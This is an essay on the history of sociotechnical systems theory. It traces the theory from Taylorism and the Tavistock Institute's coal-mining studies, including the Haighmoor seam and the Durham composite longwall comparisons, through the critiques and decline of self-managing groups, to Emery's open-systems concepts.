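# Sociotechnical systems theory: from the Tavistock coal-mining studies to lean production and AI

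## The British coal industry in the 1940s and the Tavistock researchers

Sociotechnical systems theory is an approach to designing work systems, meaning the people, equipment and tasks that together turn an input into an output. Its advocates see every work system as two interdependent parts: a social system (the workers, their roles and their relations with one another) and a technical system (tools, materials and processes). They hold that a firm should design the two together, because improving one part alone can leave the whole worse off. The idea came out of British coal mines around 1950, through the work of Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Most of the mines have since closed, and the Tavistock Institute's present-day summary, *Socio-Technical Systems*, uses supermarket self-checkouts and hospital wards as examples. Many writers now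 also use "sociotechnical" loosely, for any technology considered in its social setting. Trist himself extended the word to media and buildings in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981).

### Taylorism, mass production and the technological imperative

The work Trist and Bamforth saw underground struck them because it went against the accepted way of organising industrial labour. That way owed most to Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. In Taylor's method, a specialist timed a worker with a stopwatch, broke the job into small movements, removed the wasted ones and wrote down the quickest sequence as an instruction. Managers then chose a worker suited to that one task, tied the pay to a set rate of output, and relied on supervisors to make sure the worker followed the instruction. This arrangement, usually called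 Taylorism, moved planning from the shop floor into an office.

Mass production, or Fordism, after the car maker Henry Ford, took the division of labour further. A factory that made one standard product in very large numbers could arrange its machines in the order of assembly and have a moving line bring the work to each person and set the pace. A job could shrink to a few motions, repeated all day, that a newcomer could learn quickly. Output rose enormously, which is a good part of why managers copied the model far beyond the car industry.

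It came with a belief that Trist calls the technological imperative. Engineers chose the machinery and then drew up whatever organisation it seemed to require, and by his account everyone concerned accepted this as the rule. Nobody assessed the effect on the people in the jobs. If they were harmed, a firm could compensate with better pay and conditions or, from the interwar years, with the warmer relations between managers and workers that the "human relations" movement recommended. Practitioners still use this contrast to situate the theory. The STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)* associates Taylor with attention to the technical side of an organisation and Elton Mayo, the best-known figure of the human relations movement, with attention to the social side. Neither approach required anyone to ask whether the same machine could be used with a different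 set of jobs.

### The Tavistock group

Trist (1909–1993) had encountered the imperative before the war. He studied psychology at Cambridge, became interested in the psychologist Kurt Lewin's work and, according to the biographical note in the Wellcome Collection's *Eric Trist*, visited him in the United States before taking a post at St Andrews. In the late 1930s he joined a team studying unemployment in Dundee, where the jute mills were "rationalising" their spinning. The change put people out of work, deskilled the remaining spinners and gave managers more control over them. Some of these spinners told the interviewers that they might as well be unemployed. The arrival of time-study men, who timed work with stopwatches under Taylor's method, infuriated the unions.

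The war changed Trist's view of what groups could do. He served with the War Office Selection Boards, which picked officers for the British army. The Boards used the leaderless group, a method devised by the psychiatrist Wilfred Bion. Assessors gave a handful of candidates a task without appointing a leader, then watched who took the lead and how it passed from one man to another as the situation changed. Bion later turned to therapy groups, and looked to unconscious forces among the members to explain why groups so often obstruct the purpose they have met for. Lewin, who had left Germany for America, ran experiments that compared groups under different styles of leadership and studied what happened when members made a decision together. Trist concluded from the results that people commit themselves to action when they have helped decide on it, and that democratic groups perform better. Bion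 and Lewin had little in common as theorists, but Trist took from both the idea that a small group can regulate itself.

People who had done this army work set up the Tavistock Institute as an offshoot of the Tavistock Clinic, a London centre of psychoanalysis. The institute took shape in 1946 and became a formal body in September 1947. That year it also launched the journal *Human Relations* with Lewin's research centre in Massachusetts. Its staff practised what they called action research, which Personnel Today describes as "researchers as participants in change". They went into an organisation, helped its members change something, and studied the results.

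In its first years, the Institute worked on two industrial projects. In one, Elliott Jaques worked with the managers and workers of the Glacier Metal Company, an engineering firm with progressive personnel policies. The firm reformed its labour relations thoroughly, but Jaques's team still saw a split between the shop floor and everyone above it. Trist's explanation is that the jobs themselves had not changed. The other project, which took the researchers into the coal industry, had the more practical aim of finding and spreading ways of working that promised higher productivity without much capital spending. The Human Factors Panel, a government committee, started this project, and the Medical Research Council administered the money.

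### Coal after nationalisation

Coal was Britain's chief source of power, and post-war reconstruction needed it to be plentiful and cheap. Tailby (1990), in *Labour Utilization and Labour Management in the British Coalmining Industry, 1900–1940*, recounts that the industry produced 287 million tons in 1913 and exported a third of that. Between the wars it lost markets, lagged behind its European and American competitors in adopting new machinery, and went through labour conflict that peaked in the General Strike of 1926. The miners lost, and the owners won lower wages and longer hours. Tailby argues that the pressure to re-equip the pits fell away as a result. Machinery arrived gradually and unevenly, in an industry of many separate companies working very different seams.

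The state took over the mines in January 1947 and put them under a National Coal Board, with Divisional Boards to run the coalfields. The industry's problems continued. Mechanisation went ahead, but productivity did not keep pace. Men left in large numbers for factory jobs, and disputes remained frequent although conditions of employment had improved. Absence among the miners who stayed averaged 20%.

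That last figure is uncertain because Trist gives it without a source, thirty years after the event, and it could be confused with two other figures of the same size. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, reports that a single Durham coal face measured in the 1950s also lost 20.0% of its possible shifts. The Tavistock Institute's *Our story* credits self-managing groups in Yorkshire with reducing absence by 20%, but Trist reports only that absence among the Yorkshire crews was low.

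The Coal Board had once asked the Institute to compare a productive pit with good morale to an otherwise similar pit with low productivity and poor morale. But the researchers were unwelcome at the coal face under the Board's sponsorship, and they eventually gained access another way.

### From hand-got coal to the longwall cycle

Before mechanization, miners dug coal by hand in pairs or small groups. A hewer and his mate, perhaps with another man or a boy to move the tubs, worked their own short stretch of coal face. They cut under the coal with picks, brought it down, shovelled it into tubs, propped the roof over the cleared space and moved forward to begin again. Each man needed all the skills of the job because he might have to do any of these tasks next. The group was responsible for the entire sequence and largely ran itself. An official could hardly have supervised it closely, because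 the men were scattered in the dark over many small workings.

Electric coal-cutters and conveyor belts suited one long face better than many short ones. The longwall, a single straight face worked along its whole length, was older than the machinery, and Tailby distinguishes longwalls worked by hand from partly mechanised ones. With cutters and conveyors, it became the most common layout in Britain. Trist and his colleagues describe an arrangement typical of the years before full mechanisation. A central tunnel, or "gate", had a face 80 yards long on each side. A conveyor ran along each face and fed a main belt, which carried the coal to a hopper above the tubs. About forty men worked the unit, and they needed three shifts to remove one strip of coal from the two faces.

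1. **Cutting.** Cuttermen drove an electric machine along the face to carve a slot under the coal. "Scufflers" cleared out the slot. A driller then bored holes in the coal above it, and explosives broke the coal from the face.
2. **Filling.** On the following shift the fillers shovelled the broken coal on to the conveyor and set props and steel straps under the roof as they cleared it. Hewers with pneumatic picks took out the coal at the head of the main gate.
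3. **Moving up.** On the last shift of the cycle the "pullers" shifted the conveyor and the heavy steel roof supports, called chocks, forward into the cleared strip. Stonemen meanwhile enlarged and extended the three gateways, one in the middle and one at each end, so that these kept up with the advancing face. The cutters could then start on the next strip.

Large amounts of coal left the face on only one of the three shifts, and each shift depended on the one before it. If the fillers left coal lying, the pullers could not move the conveyor until someone cleared it. If the conveyor stayed where it was, the cutters had no room for the next cut, which put a day's coal at risk. The winding gear raised no coal on the night shift, so filling had to be done on one of the other two.

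Mechanisation was also uneven. Powered cutters prepared the coal, but men still loaded it with shovels and did much of the moving up by hand. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later argued that this unevenness upset relations among the men, which in turn kept the system from producing the economic results its planners expected. Their argument is one possible explanation for why productivity was disappointing even as mechanisation increased, though the effect would be hard to separate from other causes, such as worn-out seams and the loss of workers to factories.

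Managers staffed this system like a factory. In what the Tavistock researchers came to call the conventional longwall, each man did one task in a fixed part of the cycle and belonged to a group with its own rate of pay. The men's tasks fitted together like those on an assembly line, but the men might scarcely meet, and they had no moving line to coordinate their work. Supervisors had to coordinate it, and Trist says that their control became coercive. The hosts of the podcast *Talking About Organizations* add in *Sociotechnical Systems* that managers could no longer observe the whole operation, so new layers of officials grew up between them and the coal face.

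It is unclear how completely the old tradition died out. Trist writes that autonomous working "had disappeared" as the pits mechanised, but Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, find that group autonomy in British mining survived several attacks by management and ended only with full automation. Both can be right if the conventional longwall suppressed the tradition in some pits while miners elsewhere kept it. That seems likelier, because seams and customs varied so much across the country, and it would help explain why a new seam could bring the practice back.

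### The Haighmoor seam

The Institute was then training six postgraduate fellows for fieldwork in industry. Three had a trade union background, and Bamforth had been a miner. After a year the Institute encouraged the fellows to go back to their former industries and report anything they now saw differently. Bamforth went to the colliery in South Yorkshire where he had once worked, and came back in 1949 with news of the Haighmoor, a newly opened seam. Better roof control had made it possible to mine the seam "shortwall", on much shorter faces than usual. The area general manager, who oversaw some twenty pits, had devised the technical scheme, and the miners, with their union's support, had worked out how to man it.

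Trist promptly went to see it. He found groups that swapped roles and shifts among themselves and managed themselves with very little supervision. The groups helped one another, absence and accidents were low, and productivity was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's familiar troubles. The men explained that they had gone back to the practice of the hand-got days, when a small group took charge of the whole cycle, and had adapted it to the new conditions. They kept a higher level of mechanisation but organised the jobs around it differently, which the technological imperative did not allow for.

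This evidence has obvious limits. Trist's retrospect contains no output or accident figures for the seam, and he and Bamforth were enthusiasts from the start. The Haighmoor also differed from the rest of the pit in its layout and roof as well as its crews, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from self-management. It could still show that self-managing crews were possible in a mechanised pit.

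Local managers and the union welcomed the researchers, who hoped to help spread the scheme to other mines, but the Divisional Board refused to let the research continue. Its members wanted tighter managerial control to speed up full mechanisation, and Trist believes that they feared losing power if groups of miners gained more autonomy. They also objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the paper that Trist and Bamforth were preparing. They argued that it would raise hopes nobody could fulfil, because self-managing groups might succeed on shortwalls but could not work on the longwalls that produced most of Britain's coal. This was a fair technical doubt given what anyone knew in 1950, since forty men spread over 160 yards and three shifts cannot see and help one another as a handful of men on a short face can.

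The paper came out in *Human Relations* in 1951 as "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". Trist describes it as a paper "on conventional longwall working", and its main subject is the damage the method did to miners and their relations with one another. Later readers often mistake it for a report on the successful Yorkshire crews, and the Board's objection helps to explain why.

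The fieldwork took place in Yorkshire, but some accounts, such as Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, mistakenly place it in Durham. Trist, Higgin and colleagues carried out a later, larger study in pits in north-west Durham and published it as a book in 1963. The name of the Yorkshire colliery is less certain. Several accounts give Elsecar, near Barnsley. Contributors to a local history forum examined the evidence in a thread begun by Arevalo (2023), *Yorkshire mining and the Tavistock Institute*, and found that the Haigh Moor seam ran at Elsecar but that no primary source named the pit.

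The researchers spent the next few years looking for a coalfield where they could work. A promising project in the East Midlands ended when a new Divisional Chairman took over. New funding came through the government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. The Wellcome Collection's *National Coal Board (NCB)* records that the department handled British and American funds connected with the Marshall Plan. Durham was the only place where both the Divisional Board and the regional miners' union said they wanted the research. There, Trist's team found self-managing crews already at work on ordinary longwall faces.

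## Two ways of working a longwall face

The Durham crews let Trist's team test an idea from his 1951 paper with Bamforth on the conventional longwall. Much of that paper concerns the fillers, who made up about twenty of the forty men in a cycle. Trist and Bamforth thought the system was hardest on them. The fillers all worked at once, spread along the face in a space about two yards wide and a yard high. Each cleared his own stretch of roughly ten yards and had little contact with anyone except his immediate neighbours.

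A filler's shift could go badly for reasons he had no control over. If the cuttermen had made a poor cut, or the explosives had failed to break the coal, he had to hack it out himself. If the men on the moving shift had laid the conveyor badly, it stopped. These men worked at other times of day, so he rarely met them and could neither warn nor confront them. Every filler had the same length to clear, although some stretches lay under bad roof and some of the men were old or unwell. In the hand-got days, a hewer and his mate could slow down when the seam turned difficult and make up the coal later, but a filler who slowed down held up the whole cycle. A later collection of Tavistock papers includes the study under the title *The Stress of Isolated Dependence*, which describes his position fairly.

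Trist and Bamforth described four ways in which the men protected themselves. They called these defences, a psychoanalytic term for habits that ease distress without removing its cause. Neighbouring fillers made informal pacts to help one another, but the pacts broke down easily and left some men out. Many fillers resorted to "reactive individualism", looking after themselves, keeping secrets and manoeuvring for the better stretches. The shifts also blamed each other for whatever went wrong ("mutual scapegoating"), and since they seldom met, nobody had to answer the charge. Finally, men took days off to recover from the strain or avoid a bad stretch. Their workmates tolerated this "self-compensatory absenteeism", although it made the shift harder for those who turned up. Trist and Bamforth concluded that the fillers had settled on a low level of output because they could not sustain a higher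 one under such a system.

This interpretation is coherent, but it is based only on conventional longwalls. The same behaviour might have come from the dark, the danger and the labour of shovelling coal in a three-foot space, however the work was organised. To separate these causes, the researchers needed a longwall with the same physical conditions but a different division of work.

### One seam, two pits

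*Organizational Choice*, a 1963 book by Trist and colleagues, compares two longwall panels in Durham. The researchers tried to get as close to a controlled experiment as a working coalfield allowed. They took one panel, meaning a longwall unit with both its faces, from each of two neighbouring pits. Both panels lay in the same seam, used the same cutting equipment and required the same tasks. Neither managers nor researchers had set them up as a trial. The panels differed in how the men divided the work and the pay, and in this respect they were the two most extreme cases the team had come across.

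The conventional panel had 38 face workers in 14 single-task groups, most of them confined to one face or one gate. Each group had its own paynote, a joint statement of earnings that its members divided among themselves.

The composite panel's 41 men shared a single paynote equally. They had chosen their own teammates. All of them could fill, drill, pull and do stonework, and at least half could also cut. Management decided which jobs needed doing, and the team assigned men to them using its own rota. During the study, the average man worked at 3.6 main tasks, on 2.9 of the three shifts and in 5.5 working groups. A shift that finished its own task early went straight on to the next one in the cycle, which a shift on the conventional panel could not do because that task was assigned to other men.

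Pay also differed. Conventional groups earned piece rates for their own task (cuttermen by the yard cut, fillers by the ton filled) and separate payments for any extra jobs. The composite team received a fixed minimum that covered all the incidental work, plus a bonus for the coal the panel produced. The bonus could make up 42% of a man's potential earnings.

### Made work

Each conventional group worked as if the cycle ended with its own task. Cuttermen concentrated on yardage and did not mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers concentrated on tonnage and set their roof props with little thought for the pullers who would have to remove them. Pullers left the props they had taken down in the track of the cutting machine. The researchers found spilled coal along the conveyor, badly set timber and neglected equipment. On the composite panel, the props stood in straight lines and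 each shift left the face clear for the next, which some of the same men might well be working a fortnight later.

Trist and colleagues called the extra labour that one group creates for another "made work". They measured it by the share of time each group spent on ancillary jobs, meaning anything outside its main task and the steps essential to it, such as waiting, overtime or clearing up. On the conventional panel, these jobs took 32% of all face time. The pullers were worst affected, at 62%. The fillers left an average of 11% of the coal behind, and clearing it accounted for 43% of the pullers' extra work. The fillers lost 37% of their own time, mostly when a conveyor broke down or tubs ran short. The stonemen, who depended little on anyone else, lost 8%. On the composite panel, ancillary jobs took about 0.5% of the whole team's time.

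The researchers judged that breakdowns and other unavoidable causes explained only 7 of the 32 percentage points, and attributed the other 25 to work that groups made for one another. That looks a little high, because they also explain that cutting, scuffling and drilling did not fill a whole shift, which left those men free for other jobs. This time was still lost because each man had only one task, but no other group had caused the loss. Some of the contrast with the composite panel may also come from differences in record-keeping. Conventional groups claimed separate payment for extra jobs, so each job had to be recorded, while the composite team's fixed minimum covered such jobs in advance. Record-keeping is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, though, particularly as the state of the two faces was plain to see.

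Made work lasted because the men earned money from it. A puller was paid for shovelling up a filler's leftover coal, so he had no reason to protest and the filler had no reason to stop. The 14 groups were also competing for a share of one wage budget. They could not compete openly without damaging the solidarity miners relied on in dealing with managers, and made work let every group raise its earnings without taking anything from the others. Trist and colleagues call this collusion, though they thought the men were mostly unaware of it. Men in the same group were "marrows", the local word for workmates who share work and pay. They trusted and helped one another but were wary of men outside the group. On the composite panel, all the men were marrows to one another.

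### Absence, lost cuts and the work of supervisors

The two panels differed on nearly everything the team measured.

| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Items to settle in the pay | 170 | 7 |
| Face time on ancillary work | 32% | 0.5% |
| Possible shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
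| Cycles ahead at the end of the filling shift | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per manshift at the face | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

Men on the conventional panel missed 4.3% of their shifts without giving a reason, compared with 0.4% on the composite panel. They missed 8.9% through sickness and similar causes, compared with 4.6%, and 6.8% through accidents, compared with 3.2%. Trist and colleagues attribute the gap to the relief that rotation gave. A broken roof or uneven floor usually made the job harder for one or two groups. Men in those groups on the conventional panel either carried the extra load until conditions improved or stayed at home, while men on the composite panel could swap jobs.

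That is plausible, but the way the crews worked may not explain all of the difference. Absence among all face workers at the composite panel's pit averaged 12% during the study, well below the 20% of the conventional panel at the neighbouring pit. The pits may have differed in other ways that kept men at work. Trist wrote in 1981 that accidents, sickness and absence "were cut in half", which could suggest that one crew had improved after a change, but the published figures compare two crews at two pits.

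Delays in the cycle matter more to the theory, because the researchers could see how they arose. On the conventional panel, only fillers were assigned to fill, so if they fell behind, the manager had to pay pullers to finish the job and then bring in other men to help the pullers. The panel needed about 6% extra labour a week and still lost its first cut after 12 weeks. The composite crew dealt with delays by working faster for a while, or by doing the most urgent tasks and leaving the rest for a later shift. It needed no reinforcements in 65 weeks.

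This changed what supervisors did. On the conventional panel the deputies, the lowest rank of official, spent much of their time haggling over those 170 pay items and dealing with emergencies. The overmen above them, who each ran a shift, moved men and tubs to whichever face was furthest behind. The night shift was meant for maintenance, but its overman had to use his repair men to catch up on production, so equipment deteriorated and caused more delays. The undermanager, the next rank up, treated low productivity as unavoidable and worried about costs. He and the colliery manager had recommended the seam to the researchers as a normal, well-run one. When the researchers first showed them the results, they did not believe that the trouble came from the way the men were organised, and pointed out that the faces were near the end of their life. Some months later the researchers visited the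 new faces, which the managers had hoped would do better, and found fillers still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often.

On the composite panel the deputies had little to bargain over and did not need to push the men to work. Some felt at first that their jobs had vanished, but most moved on to safety and to making sure that tubs, timber and other supplies arrived when the crew needed them. One of the three overmen became unnecessary. The colliery manager said of the composite panels, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

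Managers and the union took a year to negotiate the composite agreement, and the talks might have failed without support from higher up. The same manager was also heavily involved with another panel, but its crew failed to become self-managing.

### How much more coal

The composite panel produced 5.3 tons per manshift (one man's work for one shift), 51% more than the conventional panel's 3.5. But the coal was thicker on the composite panel (26 inches against 21). The seam there also contained more band, the stone that runs through coal and has to come out with it (6 inches against 1½). The haulage, the belts and tubs that took the coal away, worked less well on the conventional panel.

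Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each panel could have produced at full efficiency and expressed its actual output as a share of that. They put the composite panel's potential at 5.6 tons, so its actual output of 5.3 tons was 95% of potential. For the conventional panel they give two results, 67% if poor haulage is counted against the panel and 78% if it is not. Their published estimate of 4.5 tons for its potential fits the second result, since its actual output of 3.5 tons is 78% of 4.5.

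| Measure | Conventional panel | Composite panel | Composite lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per manshift, unadjusted | 3.5 | 5.3 | 51% |
| Share of potential, no allowance for haulage | 67% | 95% | 42% |
| Share of potential, full allowance for haulage | 78% | 95% | 22% |

Together, the adjustments remove more than half of the raw gap. Most of that reduction comes from the allowance for poor haulage, and the size of this allowance is a matter of judgement. The haulage was poor partly because managers kept taking its maintenance men away to help late faces. To that extent, the conventional system caused the problem, and adjusting for it makes the conventional panel look better than it was. But the seam had also grown beyond what the original equipment could carry, which was not the face crew's fault. On this reasoning, the true lead is between 22% and 42%, and the lower end is the safer figure.

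In 1981 Trist summarised the result as output 25% higher than on a comparison face "similar in every respect" except its organisation. He gives no calculation for the figure, but it seems reasonable to quote because it is close to the cautious estimate and far from the raw one. "In every respect" is too strong, as his team had to adjust for both the seam and the haulage.

Even the 22% lead depends on the researchers' estimate of what a face could yield. If the composite panel's potential had been 6.0 tons, the crew would have achieved 88% of it, and the lead would fall to 14%. The researchers claimed to have established the direction of the difference, but perhaps not its size. They said one pair of faces could not show the average performance of either system, and they expected the better conventional faces to beat the weaker composite ones.

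### Two composite panels under strain

A neighbouring panel in the same pit had the same machinery and haulage as the composite panel, and near-identical seam conditions. Its 41 men had the same qualifications, worked under the same pay agreement, and also chose their own teammates and shared one paynote. Over time, though, they had come to organise themselves differently, and Trist and colleagues used the two panels for a second comparison.

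On this neighbouring panel, here called the fixed-job panel, the men tended to keep to one main task and one workplace, and the crew split into two teams, one for each face. On the panel from the first comparison, here called the rotating panel, two groups of 20 men swapped every fortnight between filling on one shift and pulling and stonework on another. Men moved freely between the two faces, and no job belonged to any one man. The researchers expected the rotating panel to do better because it had fewer features of a conventional longwall.

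Both panels did well. Managers had planned for them to produce half of the pit's coal with a fifth of its face workers, and the panels did so from the start. In 20 months they lost 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles. The rotating panel consistently mined 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, a difference of only 20 or 30 tons a week.

A clearer difference appeared in the last five months, when conditions got worse. The seam was thinning and the share of stone in it was rising. Managers made the machines cut deeper to keep up production, and each filler now had to move 17.5 tons per shift. The time available at the face also shrank by the equivalent of two men's work per cycle. The bonus depended only on the volume of coal, so the men earned nothing extra for moving more stone. Single days off doubled on the fixed-job panel compared with the previous five months. Nearly all the increase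 was in one-day sickness and accidents, with no significant rise in absence without a reason. Absence did not change significantly on the rotating panel.

Trist and colleagues traced this to how each crew caught up after a delay. Men on the fixed-job panel felt responsible for their own shift and refused to pass a delay on to the next, so whoever inherited a problem had to clear it at once, on top of his normal work. Men on the rotating panel knew from experience what each shift could manage, and spread the catching-up over two or three shifts. They also moved between working groups more than twice as often, so the worst jobs did not always fall to the same people. They varied the rotation when the roof was bad, putting their most experienced men on the critical jobs and keeping substitutes and less fit men away from them.

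The rotating crew also kept one face slightly ahead of the other, which made the work go more smoothly. When it needed men elsewhere, it took them from the face that was behind and concentrated the lost cuts there. The fixed-job panel, which had a separate team for each face, kept the two in step and lost cuts equally on both.

A comparison of two crews cannot support Trist and colleagues' claim that these results "show unequivocally" that the conventional features lowered performance. Each crew had worked out its own arrangements, so the men's temperaments or friendships could have shaped both the rota and the sick days. The comparison does give a detailed account of how, under fixed jobs, a heavier load could lead to absence, in two groups that were otherwise unusually alike.

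### Was it the pay?

The main weakness of the first comparison is that pay and organisation changed together. The composite crew rotated jobs and managed itself, but it also had a different pay agreement with a large bonus for output. If men work harder for money, the bonus could explain the result without self-management.

John Kelly raised this kind of objection in a 1978 article in *Human Relations*, and then more broadly in his doctoral thesis. In *Job redesign*, Kelly (1979) examined sociotechnical theory and two other approaches to improving jobs, and argued that all of them had more in common with Taylorism than their supporters admitted. For all but a minority of employees, he attributed the gains in performance to pay, control, the elimination of labour and better methods, not to more interesting work. He also argued that the changes often led to harder work and lost jobs, so employers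 and workers did not share the benefits as the theory predicted. Kelly tested his explanation against published cases and some of his own, and thought it did better than the established theories, though he admitted shortcomings in its concepts and methods.

All four causes are easy to find in the Durham figures. The crew earned a bonus. Because the men shared the money equally, each had a reason to keep an eye on the others, which is a form of control even without a supervisor. The pit needed one fewer overman and no reinforcements. Going straight on to the next task was a better method. As for lost jobs, if two panels could produce half of a pit's coal with a fifth of its face workers, a pit full of such panels would need only two-fifths of those workers. Not every face could have matched them, but miners and union officials in a shrinking industry would have had reason to make that calculation.

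Supporters of the Durham study could reply that the conventional men also worked for piece rates. If money alone explained the result, they should have worked hard too, and in a sense they did, the cuttermen for yards and the fillers for tons. The composite agreement instead rewarded finishing the cycle, but that reward is of limited use to a filler who may not do a puller's job. The shared paynote gave the men a reason to help one another, and their range of skills and freedom to move between tasks made it possible. On this view, the effects of the pay and the organisation can't usefully be separated, because each needed the other. Trist and colleagues included the equal paynote in their definition of composite working.

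Before moving to Durham, Trist's team had studied a new system of continuous mining in the East Midlands. Groups of 20 to 25 men did every operation on a single shift. They all received the same daily wage, with no bonus, and Trist reports that productivity and satisfaction were "unusually and consistently high". This is evidence that self-managing crews could do well without an output incentive, but it is weak evidence about what caused the high output, since the layout of the mine was also new.

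The best evidence against Kelly's argument comes from the two composite panels, which worked under the same pay agreement and still differed. The difference in output was small, however, so with pay held constant, the evidence for job rotation is mainly about how the crews coped with strain. This does not settle the matter in Kelly's favour, because both crews already shared most features of composite working, so comparing them could not show how much a conventional crew would gain by adopting the whole system.

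The evidence is mixed on whether the men worked harder and suffered for it. The fillers' 17.5 tons a shift for a shrinking bonus fits Kelly's description well. But the composite panel lost about half as many shifts to accidents and sickness as the conventional one, and Trist says that only one man left the composite faces in two years. If the men had felt exploited, more would probably have left, although high earnings can keep people in jobs they find exhausting.

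In the Durham study, crews with several skills, a shared wage and control over their own rota seem to have produced more coal, with fewer interruptions, than crews without them. How much each of these features contributed is unknown, so the study is weak evidence for the claim, common in later writing, that autonomy by itself raises output. But one clear case of self-managing groups working a longwall was enough to disprove the Yorkshire managers' view that they could not do so at all.

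### What became of group working

Trist and his colleague Hugh Murray sent a report on the Durham research to the National Coal Board in 1958. The Board did not dispute the results, but did nothing with them. By Trist's account, it did not want to disturb a delicate situation, because it was busy closing unprofitable pits as customers turned to oil and needed the union's goodwill for the National Power Loading Agreement. The agreement covered the men who worked with power loaders, machines that did away with the filler's job by cutting the coal and loading it on to the conveyor in one pass. Trist's chronology is loose here, as the agreement dates from 1966, eight years after the report. The Durham Miners' Association passed the report to the union's National Executive, but the Tavistock Institute never received a reply.

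Composite working developed without the Tavistock. Murray later found in the archives quite a few composite agreements from various British coalfields in the mid-1950s. Managers and unions had treated them as wage settlements and had not seen their relevance to how work should be organised. This helps to explain why composite working, though fairly widespread, had no defenders when circumstances changed.

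Changes in pay helped to end self-managing groups in the East Midlands. The union negotiated special rates for the men who ran the new machines, which divided crews whose members had all earned the same. Bonuses for particular classes of worker divided them further, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. Kelly's supporters could fairly argue that if changing the pay could destroy a self-managing group, pay must have done much to hold it together.

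In the late 1960s Murray studied pits with very advanced machinery. Men with a single speciality went wherever the mine needed them that day, through what miners called the pit market, so teams had little chance to form. Absence was high, and when a specialist stayed at home there might be nobody to replace him, which disrupted production across the mine. The problem resembled the one on the conventional longwall, but the idle equipment was more expensive. Murray's team tried to introduce multi-skilled crews, with little success.

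Meanwhile the Coal Board was taking back decisions that composite crews had made for themselves. Under the power loading agreement, deputies gained more responsibility for production and for deciding where men worked. A later incentive scheme brought back bonuses for output. Face crews received the full bonus for their own production, other underground workers 65% or 50% of the colliery average, and surface workers 40%. The scheme still rewarded each face crew as a unit, and many crews kept a good deal of independence through these changes.

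Computers did more to end the miners' autonomy. From the 1970s the Board developed a control system called MINOS, with a component named FIDO, for "Face Information Digested On-line". These systems sent information about the machines and the progress of the face to managers on the surface. Until then, miners had been free partly because few officials could see what they were doing. Miners still thought of themselves as autonomous, and managers never gained complete control, but a crew could no longer decide how to recover from a delay before anyone above ground knew about it.

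The technology made this monitoring possible but did not strictly require it. Tomaney (1991) studied the Board's restructuring in the North East, which includes Durham, and at Selby in Yorkshire. He found that the Board planned the changes centrally but that the results varied greatly from place to place. He also found worries about undisciplined workers in both cases. In his view, the restructuring owed as much to prevailing ideas about what was wrong with British industry as to the demands of the new machines.

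## Why the social and technical sides are designed together

In the Durham pits, miners had run the same machines under two kinds of work organisation, with very different results. Over the next ten years the Tavistock group tried to build a general theory on that finding. Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist, did much of this work. He had first come to the Institute on sabbatical and had studied how the supervisor's job needed to change in the East Midlands pits.

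### The enterprise as an open system

The group borrowed its basic idea, the open system, from a 1950 paper by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. A closed system exchanges no material with its surroundings. Reacting chemicals sealed in a flask, for example, settle into an equilibrium that depends on what went in at the start. An open system, such as a living body, takes material in, transforms it and passes it out, and it can stay much the same while its contents change. Bertalanffy called this a steady state. He added that an open system can return to its steady state after a disturbance and can reach the same state from different starting points, a property he called equifinality.

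A mine or a factory also depends on a flow of materials in and products out, and the composite crew that made up a delay over the next few shifts behaved much as Bertalanffy described. Equifinality appealed to the theorists because it seemed to leave room for choice. Abbas and Michael, in their review *Socio-Technical Theory* (2023), take it to mean that several designs could bring a system to a steady state. The analogy is loose, because Bertalanffy's term refers to reaching the same end from different beginnings, whereas the two Durham panels had the same machines and ended up with very different results. The Tavistock group needed only the weaker claim that more than one organisation can work with a given technology, and it already had evidence for that from the pits.

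In a 1959 monograph, Emery argued that a firm is more than an open social system, or a body of people dealing with the outside world. Those people reach their customers and suppliers through materials, machines and premises. Technology therefore "functions as one of the major boundary conditions of the social system", in a passage that Trist quotes. A boundary condition is a fact at the edge of a system that limits what can happen inside it. For example, a coal seam two feet thick and a cutter that needs a clear track limit how many men can work side by side and which job has to come first, but not who does each job or how the men divide the money. Emery concluded that nobody could work out the conditions for a firm's steady state without considering its technology.

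Emery's monograph also listed eight technical dimensions for a designer to examine, including the natural characteristics of the material, the level of mechanisation, the spread of the process over space and time, and the way maintenance works. On the social side, it listed roles, pay, supervision and workplace culture. Emery thought good personal relations could develop only once a suitable structure was in place, so he started with structure, whereas the human relations movement had started with personal relations. He also wanted to reserve the word "sociotechnical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for their output. This excluded bodies that exist mainly to shape their members' values, such as churches.

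Boxer raises a difficulty with this account in *In which socio-technical open systems reach a limit* (2023). Emery made the supervisor responsible for managing the conditions at the boundary of the workers' task. Boxer infers that the management hierarchy decides what the system is for, and that a group regulates itself only within those limits. A living thing has no such outside regulator. Boxer's description fits Durham, where management decided which jobs needed doing and the crew decided who did them. Trist accepts that no group in an organisation can be completely autonomous. Self-management in this theory means choosing how to reach a goal that somebody else has largely set.

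### From goodness of fit to joint optimisation

At first the Tavistock researchers described their aim as "goodness of fit" between people and equipment, on which both economic performance and job satisfaction depended. The phrase suits comparing existing arrangements, as the researchers had done in the mines. In 1962 they joined a programme on industrial democracy in Norway, backed by the national confederations of employers and trade unions, where they had to help design work themselves. In connection with that programme, Emery restated the aim as joint optimisation, which treats both the social and technical sides as open to change and looks for the combination that gives the best result for the whole.

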